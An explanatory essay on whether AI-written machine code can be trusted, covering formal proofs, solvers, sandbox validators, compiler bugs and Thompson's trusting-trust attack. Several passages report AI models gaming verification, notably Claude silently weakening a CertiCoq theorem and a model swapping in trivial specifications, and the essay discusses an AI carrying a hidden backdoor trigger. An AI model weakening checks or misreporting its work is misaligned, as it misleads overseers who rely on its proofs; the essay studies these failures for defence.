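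Miden is a stack machine. To add two numbers, a program puts both on a pile of values called the stack and runs an instruction that replaces the top two with their sum. The instruction doesn't name its inputs, so a reader has to keep track of everything on the stack.

The Miden team approached Trail of Bits in late 2025, about six months before the code would be ready for review. The auditors used that time to have AI agents build tools. Within a few days, Claude had written a prototype that let a code editor look up definitions and trace references. Later versions showed how each instruction changed the stack. The agents then built a decompiler, a static analysis engine and a model of the virtual machine in Lean, the language that Amazon's team used for Cedar.

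The decompiler took the most work, with more than 100 AI-written changes over several months. Miden assembly lacks much of the regularity that a compiler would have provided:

- Most routines don't declare how many inputs and outputs they have.
- Routines follow no fixed calling convention, so if the decompiler can't analyse one routine, it can't analyse the routines that call it either.
- A loop can leave extra values on the stack each time round, so the value that decides whether to continue may be in a different position on each pass.
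- The two branches of an `if` can leave different numbers of values behind.

This is the closest practical evidence for the inference about code written without a compiler, because an AI that wrote machine code directly could create the same difficulties. The auditors concluded that no decompiler could both handle every routine and be correct, so they chose to translate a well-defined part of the language correctly. Claude planned and wrote the code, and Codex reviewed it. After each new feature, agents decompiled a random selection of routines and compared the results with the assembly. They turned every mistake they found into a permanent test.

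The tools found several security flaws, one of which involved a value that the prover, the party producing the proof, supplies to the program. Such values are useful when an answer is hard to calculate but easy to check. For example, a midpoint routine could accept m from the prover after confirming that `0 <= a + b - 2*m <= 1`. Without that check, the prover could supply any number. Miden's library did not check one of these values, so a dishonest prover could have forged Falcon digital signatures and stolen money from account holders.

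Finding flaws doesn't show that the remaining code is correct. The auditors also used the Lean model to produce 95 machine-checked proofs that routines in a large part of the core library do what they should. These proofs are about the model, so they apply to the real machine only if the model matches it.

Trail of Bits sells audits, and Dahlgren has an interest in presenting the work favourably, but the firm has published its tools, so other people can test them. An ordinary binary would be harder to translate in one respect, because Miden's routines had names and some had written descriptions. The preparation took six months for one small language. For x86 and ARM, tools such as Ghidra already do much of that work, and agents could concentrate on whatever those tools fail to decompile.

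## Can machine code be proved correct without anyone reading it?

A proof can cover every input, including a trigger hidden among 2⁶⁴ pairs of numbers. People can rely on a proof about machine code without reading the code, as long as they read the statement being proved and know the proof's assumptions. Trail of Bits' 95 proofs for Miden were about a simulated machine, but researchers have also proved facts about the machine code that ordinary processors run, starting decades before AI could write it.

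### What a proof needs

A proof starts from a formal model of the processor, which defines mathematically what each instruction does to the registers and memory. For `shr edi, 1`, the fourth instruction in version A of the midpoint function, the model has to define the new value of edi as half its old value, rounded down, and the upper half of rdi as zero. It also has to cover the flags, single bits that record facts such as whether a result was zero. Dasgupta, Park and colleagues modelled 3,155 variants of x86-64 instructions in *A Complete Formal Semantics of x86-64 User-Level Instruction Set Architecture* (2019). They tested the model on more than 7,000 cases and found errors in the processor's reference manual.

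A proof also needs a specification that a computer can interpret, such as the rule `0 <= a + b - 2*m <= 1` for the midpoint m of a and b. A fuller specification would also require the function to leave rbx and the other protected registers unchanged and to write nothing to memory.

Finally, a checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light each have a small core that does this. It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, because the core rejects any step that doesn't follow.

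For version A, the first half of the proof applies the model to one instruction at a time. The register esi holds b throughout.

| After this instruction | eax holds | edi holds |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | anything | a |
| `mov eax, edi` | a | a |
| `and eax, esi` | a AND b | a |
| `xor edi, esi` | a AND b | a XOR b |
| `shr edi, 1` | a AND b | ⌊(a XOR b)/2⌋ |
| `add eax, edi` | (a AND b) + ⌊(a XOR b)/2⌋ | ⌊(a XOR b)/2⌋ |

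The second half shows that the final value of eax is the midpoint. It uses the identity behind version A, a + b = 2(a AND b) + (a XOR b). In each binary column, both sides are 0 if neither bit is 1, 1 if exactly one bit is 1, and 2 if both are. Multiplying each column by its place value and adding the columns gives the identity for whole numbers.

Since a AND b is a whole number, halving both sides and rounding down gives ⌊(a + b)/2⌋ = (a AND b) + ⌊(a XOR b)/2⌋. The left side never exceeds 2³² − 1, so the last addition can't overflow, and eax holds the right answer for every pair.

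The proof has assumptions too. The last instruction, `ret`, jumps to an address that the caller left in memory, so the proof has to assume that this address is valid. It also assumes that the eleven bytes don't change while they run. The earlier Python harness put them in memory that was both executable and writable, where a fault elsewhere in the process could have overwritten them.

### All 2⁶⁴ pairs at once

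A solver can replace the argument about columns. It searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, so a tester can describe a counterexample and have the solver look for one. This script uses Z3, a free solver from Microsoft:

```python
from z3 import BitVecs, Extract, LShR, Solver, ZeroExt, sat

a, b = BitVecs("a b", 32)
total = ZeroExt(1, a) + ZeroExt(1, b)        # 33 bits, so no overflow
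correct = Extract(31, 0, LShR(total, 1))

version_a = (a & b) + LShR(a ^ b, 1)
version_b = LShR(a + b, 1)

for answer in (version_a, version_b):
    solver = Solver()
    solver.add(answer != correct)
    result = solver.check()
    print(result, solver.model() if result == sat else "")
```

For version A the answer is `unsat` (unsatisfiable), which means no pair of numbers makes the function wrong. For version B the answer is `sat`, along with a pair whose sum is at least 2³², such as 4,294,967,295 and 1.

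Instead of trying the pairs one by one, the solver rewrites the formulas in terms of single bits, including the carries that each addition passes from one column to the next. Version A's addition has different carries from a + b, but a fixed relation links the two sets, and if the relation holds in one column, it holds in the next. Each column has two input bits and a carry, so confirming this takes eight cases per column, or 256 for 32 columns. Real solvers follow a less orderly sequence of steps but save work in a similar way. When a few chosen bits lead to a contradiction, the solver records the reason and rules out every pair that contains the same bits.

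In the script, a person translated the instructions into formulas. That is acceptable for an illustration but unsafe in practice, because the translation could leave out version B's overflow, as the Python translation did earlier. A proper tool uses the processor model to derive the formulas from the bytes.

Multiplication is hard for solvers because a single bit of the result can depend on most of the input bits. Loops are also hard because the number of passes isn't known in advance. The usual remedy is an invariant, a statement that is true before every pass through the loop. In a binary search, the invariant is that the item, if it is in the list, lies between the two current limits. Proving that one pass preserves the invariant covers any number of passes, but a person or an AI normally has to think of the invariant.

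### Comparing the code with a simpler program

If a readable reference implementation exists, a solver can check the machine code against that instead of against a formula. This idea comes from compiler research. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each translation a compiler makes instead of proving the whole compiler correct. With this approach, the translator doesn't have to be trusted, so it could be an AI.

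Alive2 (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) does this for LLVM, comparing a function in the compiler's intermediate representation before and after an optimisation. It found 47 new bugs when run on LLVM's own tests. Alive2 accepts the new version if the original allowed all of the new version's possible behaviours, so it wouldn't have made Codex's mistake of treating undefined behaviour as a fault. It checks only a fixed number of passes through each loop to limit the work, so it can miss a fault that appears in a later pass.

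A newer tool, arm-tv, extends the comparison to machine code for ARM processors. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, which found 45 previously unknown bugs in the part of LLVM that produces ARM instructions. It also checks the calling convention, so it would catch a function that overwrites a protected register. A customer could compile a plain C reference to the intermediate representation and use arm-tv to compare the result with an AI's ARM code. However, the tool's developers designed it for compiler output, and it might not work on code with an unusual structure.

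The producer of the code can also supply the proof. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula worked out how a computer could safely accept machine code from a stranger:

1. The computer's owner publishes a policy, for example that code may read only certain memory.
2. The producer sends the code together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's software examines the instructions and calculates the statement that needs proving.
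4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes that statement.

If someone alters the code on the way, step 3 yields a different statement and the old proof will usually fail. If the proof still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy. Necula and Peter Lee had tried the method in 1996 on packet filters, short programs that decide which network traffic to let through, written by hand in assembly. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran at full speed. The proofs showed that a filter was safe, for example that it stayed within the packet, but not that it chose the right packets.

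An AI suits the role of the producer. It may need days and many failed attempts to find a proof, but the customer only has to run the checker. No tool can settle every case, but the customer can refuse any code that comes without a proof. The AI can then choose instructions that are easier to reason about.

### Machine code that already has proofs

CryptOpt (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) is the closest precedent for AI-written machine code. It uses random search to write assembly for cryptographic arithmetic. Starting from a working program, it makes a random change, such as moving an instruction or replacing it with another that does the same job, then times the result on the processor and keeps the faster version. Only the timings determine the final order of the instructions, so a reader would find no design to follow. An equivalence checker then proves that the assembly agrees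 with a simple program. Both the simple program and the checker have been proved correct in Rocq. On recent Intel processors, CryptOpt produced the fastest known code for the arithmetic of Curve25519, which helps secure web connections.

CryptOpt works partly because its task is narrow. Its routines have no loops or branches, and each random change is of a kind that should preserve the result. An AI that writes code without these limits could produce correct code that such a checker fails to verify.

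Amazon's s2n-bignum is a library of routines for arithmetic on very large whole numbers, written by programmers in x86 and ARM assembly. For each routine, a proof in HOL Light shows that the assembled machine code satisfies a mathematical statement, for instance that the output is the product of the two inputs. The proof no longer applies if any byte changes. People guided these proofs, which made it possible to verify large multiplications that a solver can't verify on its own.

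Both projects deal with short routines. seL4 is much larger, though still small for an operating-system kernel. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in 2009 that its C code meets a formal specification, and Sewell, Myreen and Klein extended the result to the binary in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013). One tool converted the ARM machine code into mathematical functions and proved that each function matched the instructions. The team then showed, mostly by using solvers, that these functions agreed with about 9,500 lines of C. They compiled the kernel with an ordinary copy of GCC and didn't have to trust it. The proof didn't cover the kernel's handwritten assembly or some of the code that controls hardware.

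An AI-written kernel with no C version would lack the middle step. Somebody would have to either prove directly that the binary meets the specification, which is a much bigger step, or have an AI write the C as well.

### Staying within bounds

Proving that code can't touch forbidden memory is much easier than proving that its answers are right. A validator can often prove memory safety automatically, without a specification from the customer.

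Google's Native Client, which Yee, Sehr and colleagues described in 2009, let web pages run x86 machine code in a browser. A validator with fewer than 600 statements of C checked the code. No instruction could cross a 32-byte boundary, and the code had to clear the last five bits of any calculated address before jumping to it, so that the jump landed on a boundary. These rules let the validator find every instruction in one pass and ensured that the program would never jump into the middle of one. The validator then rejected dangerous instructions, such as direct requests to the operating system, while the processor confined memory accesses to an assigned area.

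Native Client would have rejected version A because `ret` jumps to an address from memory without clearing any bits. If `ret` were replaced by a permitted sequence, the validator would have accepted both versions. Its approval is enough for a customer to run a game safely, but a payroll program that stays within its memory can still pay the wrong people.

Google later abandoned Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, a portable format with similar aims. WebAssembly functions declare the types of their inputs and outputs, jumps can go only to marked places, and memory accesses must stay inside a block that belongs to the program. A browser checks the format quickly before running anything. A compiler must still turn WebAssembly into machine code, and a fault in the compiler can undo the protection. In 2021 the developers of one such compiler, Cranelift, fixed a fault that sometimes made it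 extend a 32-bit number to 64 bits as if the number were signed. A program might have used this fault to reach memory outside its block.

Linux accepts small programs into its kernel in a format called eBPF. The kernel's verifier follows the possible paths through a program and tracks the range of values that each register can hold. It allows the program to run only if it finds that every memory access is within bounds and that the program is certain to finish. The verifier stops after examining a million instructions, so it rejects some harmless programs. It has also accepted harmful ones. In 2021 researchers disclosed that it miscalculated ranges after 32-bit AND, OR and XOR operations, and attackers could use the error to take over the kernel.

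One way to prevent such faults is to prove the validator correct. In *RockSalt* (2012), Morrisett, Tan and colleagues proved a validator for Native Client's rules correct, and it was smaller and faster than Google's.

### Proofs and checked designs from AI

People wrote the proofs for s2n-bignum and seL4, but AI has since written a proof of comparable difficulty for part of a compiler. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did this for CertiCoq, which translates programs from Rocq's own language into C or WebAssembly. One of the compiler's steps gives every intermediate result a name. For example, it would turn the midpoint calculation (a + b)/2 into "let s be a + b, let m be s/2, return m". Claude wrote a proof that this step never changes what a program computes.

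Experts had taken several months to prove a related step, and their proof served as a template. Claude first tried to finish a partial proof of about 1,200 lines that a person had abandoned, but it kept repeating the same failed attempts. It did better after starting again from the template, sometimes working for hours unattended. The finished proof took about 96 hours and has 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 for the human one. Paraskevopoulou guided Claude in ordinary language and repaired two commands near the end of one file, but didn't record how much time this supervision took.

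Claude's proof covers only programs that finish. The human proof also covered programs that run forever, using a method that counts steps and requires the translated program to take at least as many as the original. Claude found a counterexample in which the original took three steps and the translation took two. But it had also quietly removed the step count from the statement, put a zero in its place and proved the weaker result. The change was discovered only during work on the top-level theorem. Rocq's checker accepted the proof because it was a valid proof of the weaker statement.

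This proof concerns a compiler's translation between two languages, so it is indirect evidence about machine code. An AI proving its own binary correct would also have to reason about registers and memory, and it might have no similar proof to use as a template. But templates should be common for routines like those in s2n-bignum, where many proofs resemble each other.

Chip design offers evidence from a commercial product. Engineers can't repair a chip's circuits after manufacture, and they have used equivalence checking for decades. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model rewrote circuits for AMD's main graphics processor and used tools from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, to verify that each rewrite preserved the circuit's behaviour. The rewrites improved power, speed and area by up to 14%, and AMD has sent some of them for manufacture.

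OpenAI estimates that its models' changes to Jalapeño, the company's own chip, saved about 13% of the circuit area in one major unit and 10% in another. One new multiplier was about 15% smaller than the old one and gave its answer after one clock cycle instead of two. A checker that compared the two multipliers' outputs on every cycle would report a mismatch, so an engineer has to decide which timing differences are acceptable before a proof can begin.

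These engineers could judge the changes themselves, unlike a customer with an unreadable binary. According to *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations that would've taken humans weeks*, OpenAI president Brockman said experts looked at the optimisations afterwards and recognised ideas from their own lists. Richard Ho, the company's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware that the team relied on standard tools for final approval because "there's no real alternative today". That approval includes checks on timing and electrical interference, which a proof about the circuit's logic would not cover.

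OpenAI also had its models design complete small processors, but checked the designs only in simulation. The models scored higher when they worked from written requirements than when they improved an existing design. OpenAI suggests this may be partly because the designs written from requirements left out features of the original processors, such as performance counters and extra instructions, that did little for speed on the test programs. An equivalence check against the original processor would have exposed any such omission.

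GPU kernels pose a different problem because a fast kernel rounds differently from a simple one, so even good code fails a check for strict equivalence. Mirage (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which finds fast kernels by automated search, avoids rounding in its checks by using whole-number remainders after division by a prime. For formulas made of additions and multiplications, a few random tests are then almost as good as a proof. Two different formulas of degree d agree on at most d/p of inputs, where p is the prime. With a degree of 10 and a prime near 2³¹, one random test would miss a difference less than once in 200 million tries. These tests check only the formulas, not rounding or the final machine code.

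### Proving the wrong statement

Suppose an AI writes a specification for the midpoint function that forbids the caller from supplying two numbers whose sum is 2³² or more. Version B then has a valid proof. The danger is greater when the AI also writes the code, because a weak specification makes the AI's job easier.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. A model receives a request in ordinary language, writes a formal specification, then writes code that a verifier checks against that specification. The benchmark has 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. A solution counts only if the verifier accepts the code and the specification covers a list of requirements that people prepared and the model can't see. The specification's conditions on the inputs must not be stricter than those on the list, so the specification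 that suits version B would fail. Its guarantees about the output must not be weaker than those on the list, so guaranteeing only that the midpoint lies between a and b would also fail.

Qian and colleagues found that the specifications written by the models were a major bottleneck. More elaborate specifications didn't necessarily help, because they give the verifier more to prove. Results improved when the model listed the requirements one at a time before formalising them, then repaired its code using the verifier's feedback. Claude Sonnet 5 did best with this method.

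A smaller experiment shows how a model can change the task when a proof is difficult. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, translate ten Python functions into a language designed for proofs and add specifications, with up to ten attempts at each. When the model couldn't prove complicated claims about the output, it used the simplest specification instead. For a function that adds up a list, it also replaced the loop with a different method before the proof succeeded. The proof was then about the new program and gave little assurance about the original Python. For the same reason, a proof about a binary has to start from its exact bytes.

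Some of these faults are possible to detect mechanically. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, lists eight ways in which a valid proof can give false assurance and proposes a check for each. Five of them could affect the midpoint function:

| What is wrong | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule never applies | A rule for sums below zero, when both inputs are unsigned | Prove that no input can trigger the rule |
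| The rules conflict | The same 32 bits must count as −2 in one rule and as 4,294,967,294 in another | Find an input for which no answer satisfies every rule |
| The request leaves the answer open | "Return the average", with nothing about rounding | Find two different answers that both satisfy the rules |
| The rules are too weak | The answer must lie between a and b | Alter the program and see whether any rule fails |
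| The rules don't match the request | The customer meant temperatures, but the rules assume unsigned numbers | Have two people or AIs write the rules separately, then find an input on which they disagree |

Only the last fault needs a person's judgement, and the person can judge an example instead of a formula. If one set of rules treats the inputs as signed and the other doesn't, a solver can find inputs on which they differ, such as −2 and 0, and the customer can confirm that the midpoint should be −1.

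Shashank tried the checks on ten programming tasks, each with a planted conflict. In one, an online shop offered free shipping from $50 but also required that adding items never lower the charge. A $49.99 order cost $54.98 with shipping and a $50.00 order cost $50.00, so no program could obey both rules. Three language models noticed the conflict and resolved it in three different ways, and each model's program passed that model's own tests. Across all ten tasks, the models' own tests accepted all 33 violations of the requests. Shashank's method accepted three, all in one task where both sets of rules and all three models' programs were based on the same reading of an ambiguous phrase. The programs were source code, but most of the checks concern the request and need no code.

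Another defence is a specification that users can read. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, argue that only users can confirm what they meant, so a formal specification should read almost like ordinary English. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for setting up computers remotely. A user who wants to move a file would approve a line such as `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`.

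Councilman and colleagues asked six language models to "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b", meaning that both locations were on the remote computer. All six wrote code that copied the file from the controlling computer instead. Comparing the models' answers would not have exposed the misunderstanding, but a user could spot it in the formal version of the request.

On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. The experiment didn't include having an AI translate the user's request into the formal language, a step that could introduce a new misunderstanding. Astrogator also depends on a database of facts about its narrow field, such as the names a piece of software has on different systems. A similar language for payroll or banking would need its own database, but that language could work for binaries as well as source code, because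 the specification describes only what the program should achieve.

### What the processor model leaves out

A proof based on registers and memory doesn't cover how long the code takes to run. The password checker that leaks its password through its timing could still have a flawless proof that it accepts only the right password. The s2n-bignum routines avoid this leak by running in a time that doesn't depend on secret values, a requirement separate from computing the correct answer.

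Some behaviour surprised even the processor's designers. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the way processors execute instructions before determining whether those instructions should run. For example, a processor may briefly read past the end of a list while it is still checking whether the position is valid. It discards the result, but the read leaves traces in the cache, a small fast memory, and an attacker can measure them. The usual models of instructions don't include a cache, so a proof that code stays within its bounds would not have ruled out the leak.

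Researchers can add timing or caches to a model, but this makes proofs harder. They can also test a model by running the same instructions on a real chip. An AI that writes machine code could also use only the few dozen instructions that people have modelled and tested most thoroughly. Version A needs only six. The simple model is probably good enough for a midpoint function that handles no secret data.

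### What people still have to trust

Even a correct proof depends on a trusted base, everything that must be right for the proof to guarantee that the code works as intended. For machine code, this includes the specification, the processor model, the proof checker, the chip, and any surrounding software that has not been proved correct.

That surrounding software is often the weak point. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most arose where the proven code met unproven code, for example when the proof relied on a false assumption about the network or file system. Ordinary testing of those boundaries found 13 of the 16. A customer with a proven binary should therefore still run the kind of harness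 described earlier.

Proof checkers have faults too. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues reported that developers had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) found 45 bugs in Z3 and another leading solver, CVC4, by generating test formulas, and 29 of them could make a solver give a wrong answer. Few people would hit such a bug by accident, but an AI that tries thousands of proofs and keeps whatever passes might, just as an AI that keeps changing its code can hit a gap in the tests.

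A good defence is to have the solver output a proof that a second, much simpler program can check. Lean can already do this for formulas about fixed-size numbers, including the one for version A. A customer can also run a proof through two checkers written by different people, so that a false proof would pass only if both checkers had faults that let it through.

### Proofs for large programs

The seL4 project took about 20 person-years, including the development of its tools, and produced roughly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 10,000 lines of C. Few companies could afford that for ordinary software. If an AI could keep up Claude's pace on CertiCoq, about 81 lines an hour, it would write 200,000 lines in a little over 100 days. This estimate is rough because Claude had a template and the difficulty of a proof doesn't depend only on its length. Many agents working at once on separate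 parts could take less time.

Changing the code adds work. If an AI rewrites a binary to make it faster, the old proof no longer applies to the new bytes. Checking that the two versions are equivalent may be enough, because the properties proved for the old version then hold for the new one. If the behaviour changes as well, someone has to revise the specification, and people have to read the revised parts.

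For a large program, it seems more practical to prove a few critical parts correct and restrict what the rest can do. In a banking system, a short routine might decide whether a payment may leave an account. An AI could supply that routine along with a proof, while the screens, reports and search functions run inside a validated sandbox that can reach the accounts only through the routine. Finding wrong figures in the reports would still require tests, but a fault in the reporting code could not move money unless the routine allowed it.

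## Is this like trusting a compiler, or should AI keep writing source code?

Almost nobody reads the machine code that compilers produce, and some people expect AI-written machine code to earn the same trust. Trail of Bits heard this comparison repeatedly at a meeting of AI engineers in late 2025. The people making it argued that some programmers resisted C forty years ago because it gave them less control than assembly, and that today's doubts about AI are the same kind of resistance.

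An essay by Mechanical Orchard, a company that uses AI to modernise mainframe software, puts the case better. Early compilers produced assembly that was slow, hard to read and full of useless instructions, but programmers accepted it anyway. People trust compilers because they have worked many times and haven't done anything bad for a long time. Consistent output can't be the reason, because some compilers don't always produce the same code. A JavaScript engine, which compiles a program while running it, may keep changing the machine code for a single loop. Kate Spinney, an engineer at the company, has proposed a similar standard for AI, based on experience. She would stop reading its code once she had spent five hours on a large amount of it and found nothing she wanted to remove or change substantially.

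Compilers took time to become trustworthy. In *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, Loukides (2024) recalls that early compilers had bugs and that each vendor's had its own quirks, so programmers read the assembly code when a fault puzzled them. AI may be at that stage now.

Mechanical Orchard is right that determinism matters less than people think. Once an AI has written a binary, the bytes stay the same, however unpredictably the AI chose them. But a good record is stronger evidence for a compiler than for an AI. A compiler applies the same rules to every program, and millions of people use it, so a fault that one of them reports can be fixed for all. An AI writes a new program each time. Its record shows roughly how often it makes mistakes, but repairing one customer's binary doesn't repair the next customer's. The essay's author partly agrees, and would trust a tool with tens of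 thousands of users more than a program that an AI had written for one person, who would be the first to run it.

### How far compilers have earned trust

Compilers are less reliable than their reputation suggests. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing with Csmith, the program generator that Regehr later used on Claude's compiler, and reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong machine code for others. GCC's developers rated 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to hold up a release.

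A faulty version of GCC that came with Ubuntu, a popular Linux system, miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true. The program stored 1 as a signed number and 255 as an unsigned one, which is also the difference between the midpoint functions for temperatures and for large numbers.

Yang and colleagues also ran a million random programs through versions of GCC and LLVM from several years. The newest GCC produced wrong code for about 54 programs in a million and the newest LLVM for about 2, compared with 75,000 for a 2008 version of LLVM. These rates are hard to apply to ordinary software because Csmith combines C features in unusual ways, which makes faults more likely to appear, but LLVM's developers had already fixed many of the bugs Csmith exposed.

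In Yang and colleagues' tests, whenever compilers disagreed about a program, the majority was right, and they never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most of the faulty AI-written programs shared a single mistake. Yang and colleagues suspect that compilers fail differently because they represent programs differently internally. The input probably matters too, because a Csmith program has only one meaning under the C standard, whereas the AI systems had all misread the same passage of an English specification.

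CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning, did much better. Csmith found six faults in the stage that first interprets the C code, which the proof didn't cover. One made a function return 0 when it checked whether −1 is at most 1, again because of a confusion about signs. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of that stage.

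Two other faults came from the model of the processor. The model set no limit on the size of a number in a PowerPC instruction, so CompCert could produce one too large for its 16-bit field. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted. After the repairs, Yang and colleagues tested the development version for about six years of processor time without finding any wrong code. It was the only compiler they tested in which they found none.

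### What an English request lacks

CompCert's developers could prove their compiler correct because both its input and its output have exact meanings. The same exactness settles who is at fault when a program goes wrong. Suppose a programmer writes the midpoint function in C:

```c
unsigned midpoint(unsigned a, unsigned b) {
    return (a + b) / 2;
}
```

An optimising compiler for x86-64 will normally turn this into version B. The C standard requires unsigned sums to wrap round when they overflow, so version B is a correct translation and the mistake is the programmer's. A compiler that produced version A would have a bug, even though version A is what the programmer wanted.

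If a customer asks an AI in English for "the average of two numbers", nobody can tell the two kinds of mistake apart, because version A, version B and the function for temperatures are all guesses at what the customer meant. Trail of Bits gives the example of asking an AI to add error handling to a function. The AI might add input checks, return error codes, catch exceptions or log errors, and it might choose differently next time.

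In 2023 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called English "the hottest new programming language" (Kemper 2025, *When the Vibes Are Off*). Like English, C has gaps in its meaning. The 1999 C standard contains 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which it sets no requirements, and 52 more for which a compiler may choose between several results. But the standard identifies these cases, which nobody could do for English, so Csmith could be designed to avoid them or make them harmless.

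Trail of Bits considers determinism the crucial difference between a compiler and an AI. Preserving meaning, which its essay also discusses, seems more important, because a deterministic AI could still turn the same request into the same wrong binary every time. Loukides has a more practical objection to treating the request as the program, which is that models change. A new model will write different code from the same words, so a customer who wants one small feature may get a completely different program.

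Trusting AI-written machine code is much more like trusting a compiler if the customer supplies a formal specification or a readable reference implementation. Either one defines the right output for every input, so equivalence checking can compare the AI's binary with it, however unpredictable the AI is.

Even a correct compiler preserves only what its language can express. C has no way to require that code always take the same time. A compiler may therefore turn a password check that examines all eight bytes into one that stops at the first wrong byte, since both accept the same password. According to Trail of Bits, programmers long had no good way to prevent this, so they wrote assembly by hand. The firm has now added features to LLVM that keep the timing constant.

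### The compiler that hid its own fault

A programmer can also deliberately make a compiler insert malicious code into the programs it compiles. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He starts with a change to the C compiler that makes it add a secret password, valid for every account, whenever it compiles the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so Thompson added a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes into the new compiler whenever it compiles its own source code.

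The attacker compiles the altered source once, installs the resulting binary and restores the original source code. From then on, the source code of the compiler and the login program is clean, but every new copy of the compiler contains the attack. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they didn't create themselves, and that reading source code won't protect them. He credited the idea, by then about ten years old, to an Air Force study of an earlier operating system.

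Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out how to detect the attack with a second compiler. In the usual case, where a compiler was used to compile its own source code, the check has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. The resulting binary will have different bytes from the suspect one, but it should follow the rules in the source code.
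2. Use that new binary to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect binary, bit for bit.

Two compilers that follow the same rules should turn the same source code into the same bytes. If the files match, the suspect binary does what its source code describes, so people can learn about the binary by reading that code. The unrelated compiler can have bugs or produce slow code, as long as it compiles this one program correctly and doesn't contain the same attack. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC and a small one with a planted attack.

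An AI could have a similar hidden habit, such as adding a trigger to every program that controls access to accounts. The habit would be in the model's weights, which are even harder to read than machine code. Wheeler's method can't detect it, because no source code determines which bytes the AI should produce. Two AIs without the habit might write a midpoint function with different bytes, so a mismatch wouldn't show that either had been compromised. McDanel's proposal to compare the probabilities that several models assign to each program is a much weaker substitute.

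If the AI writes source code instead, it has to put the trigger in that code, where people and analysis tools can look for it. The customer can compile the program with a compiler that the AI didn't help write.

### Reading a program or experimenting on it

Nir Shavit, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks readable code will disappear regardless. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), he points out that chess and Go programs first imitated people, then played against themselves and found better moves, some of which grandmasters struggle to explain. AI's code looks familiar today because models learned from people's code. As models learn to optimise, Shavit expects them to find methods that "work well and read terribly". The OpenAI engineers who couldn't explain parts of Codex's code for the Jalapeño chip may have already seen this begin.

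On this view, programs will become "algorithmic objects", which people understand mainly by experimenting on them. Looking inside will be possible but take a lot of work, and may not reveal much. People will rely on trusted AI tools to check whether a program is correct, fast and safe. Shavit compares this to how managers already depend on programmers whose code they don't read. One advantage is that nobody needs to keep the code readable for human maintainers, because the AI that wrote it can always analyse or change it later.

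The analogy with physics has a serious weakness. Physicists can generalise from experiments because nature follows the same laws where nobody has measured, but a program may contain a trigger that makes it behave differently on inputs nobody has tested. Experiments on programs therefore support weaker conclusions than experiments on steel or light, unless someone can also examine the code or prove something about it.

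The AI that wrote the binary may also be unavailable later, because companies retire models. Its successor would have to study the binary from scratch. The successor might be good at this, but models still made mistakes when Leith asked them to recover message formats from Apple's machine code.

According to Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, predictions like Shavit's have been made before. People expected COBOL to let business executives write their own software, new languages in the 1980s to replace professional programmers, and, later, diagrams to replace code. Each time, programmers ended up with a different kind of code. Thoughtworks argues that the same will happen with prompts, because a request for a large system has to cover rules for valid data, recovery from errors and events that happen at the same time. A request detailed enough to leave the AI nothing to guess is a form of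 source code.

That goes too far. The rule `0 <= a + b - 2*m <= 1` is unambiguous, but it gives no method for finding m. Precise descriptions can also be much shorter than programs. Amazon's readable model of Cedar had about a seventh as many lines as the Rust code it described. But Thoughtworks seems right about the more important point, that people need something precise under version control that they can read and argue about. It could be source code, a specification or a reference implementation, but not an English prompt.

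Trail of Bits describes what can go wrong when an AI lacks such context. A user of the firm's tool for detecting copied code reported a crash, and Claude blamed a function that called itself repeatedly. It rewrote the function and submitted a detailed explanation. The crash stopped, but the tool no longer produced any output. The crash had actually happened because the user's project contained two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which Macs normally treat as the same name. The reviewer, who had written the original function, discovered this by restoring the original code, running the tests and using his knowledge of the function.

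The essay dates from December 2025, and its claim that AI was "not even close" to people's error rate is probably out of date. Its recommendations have held up better. Trail of Bits wants tools that prove an AI's changes preserve a program's meaning, and wants AI to assemble programs from verified parts instead of, say, writing a new login system each time.

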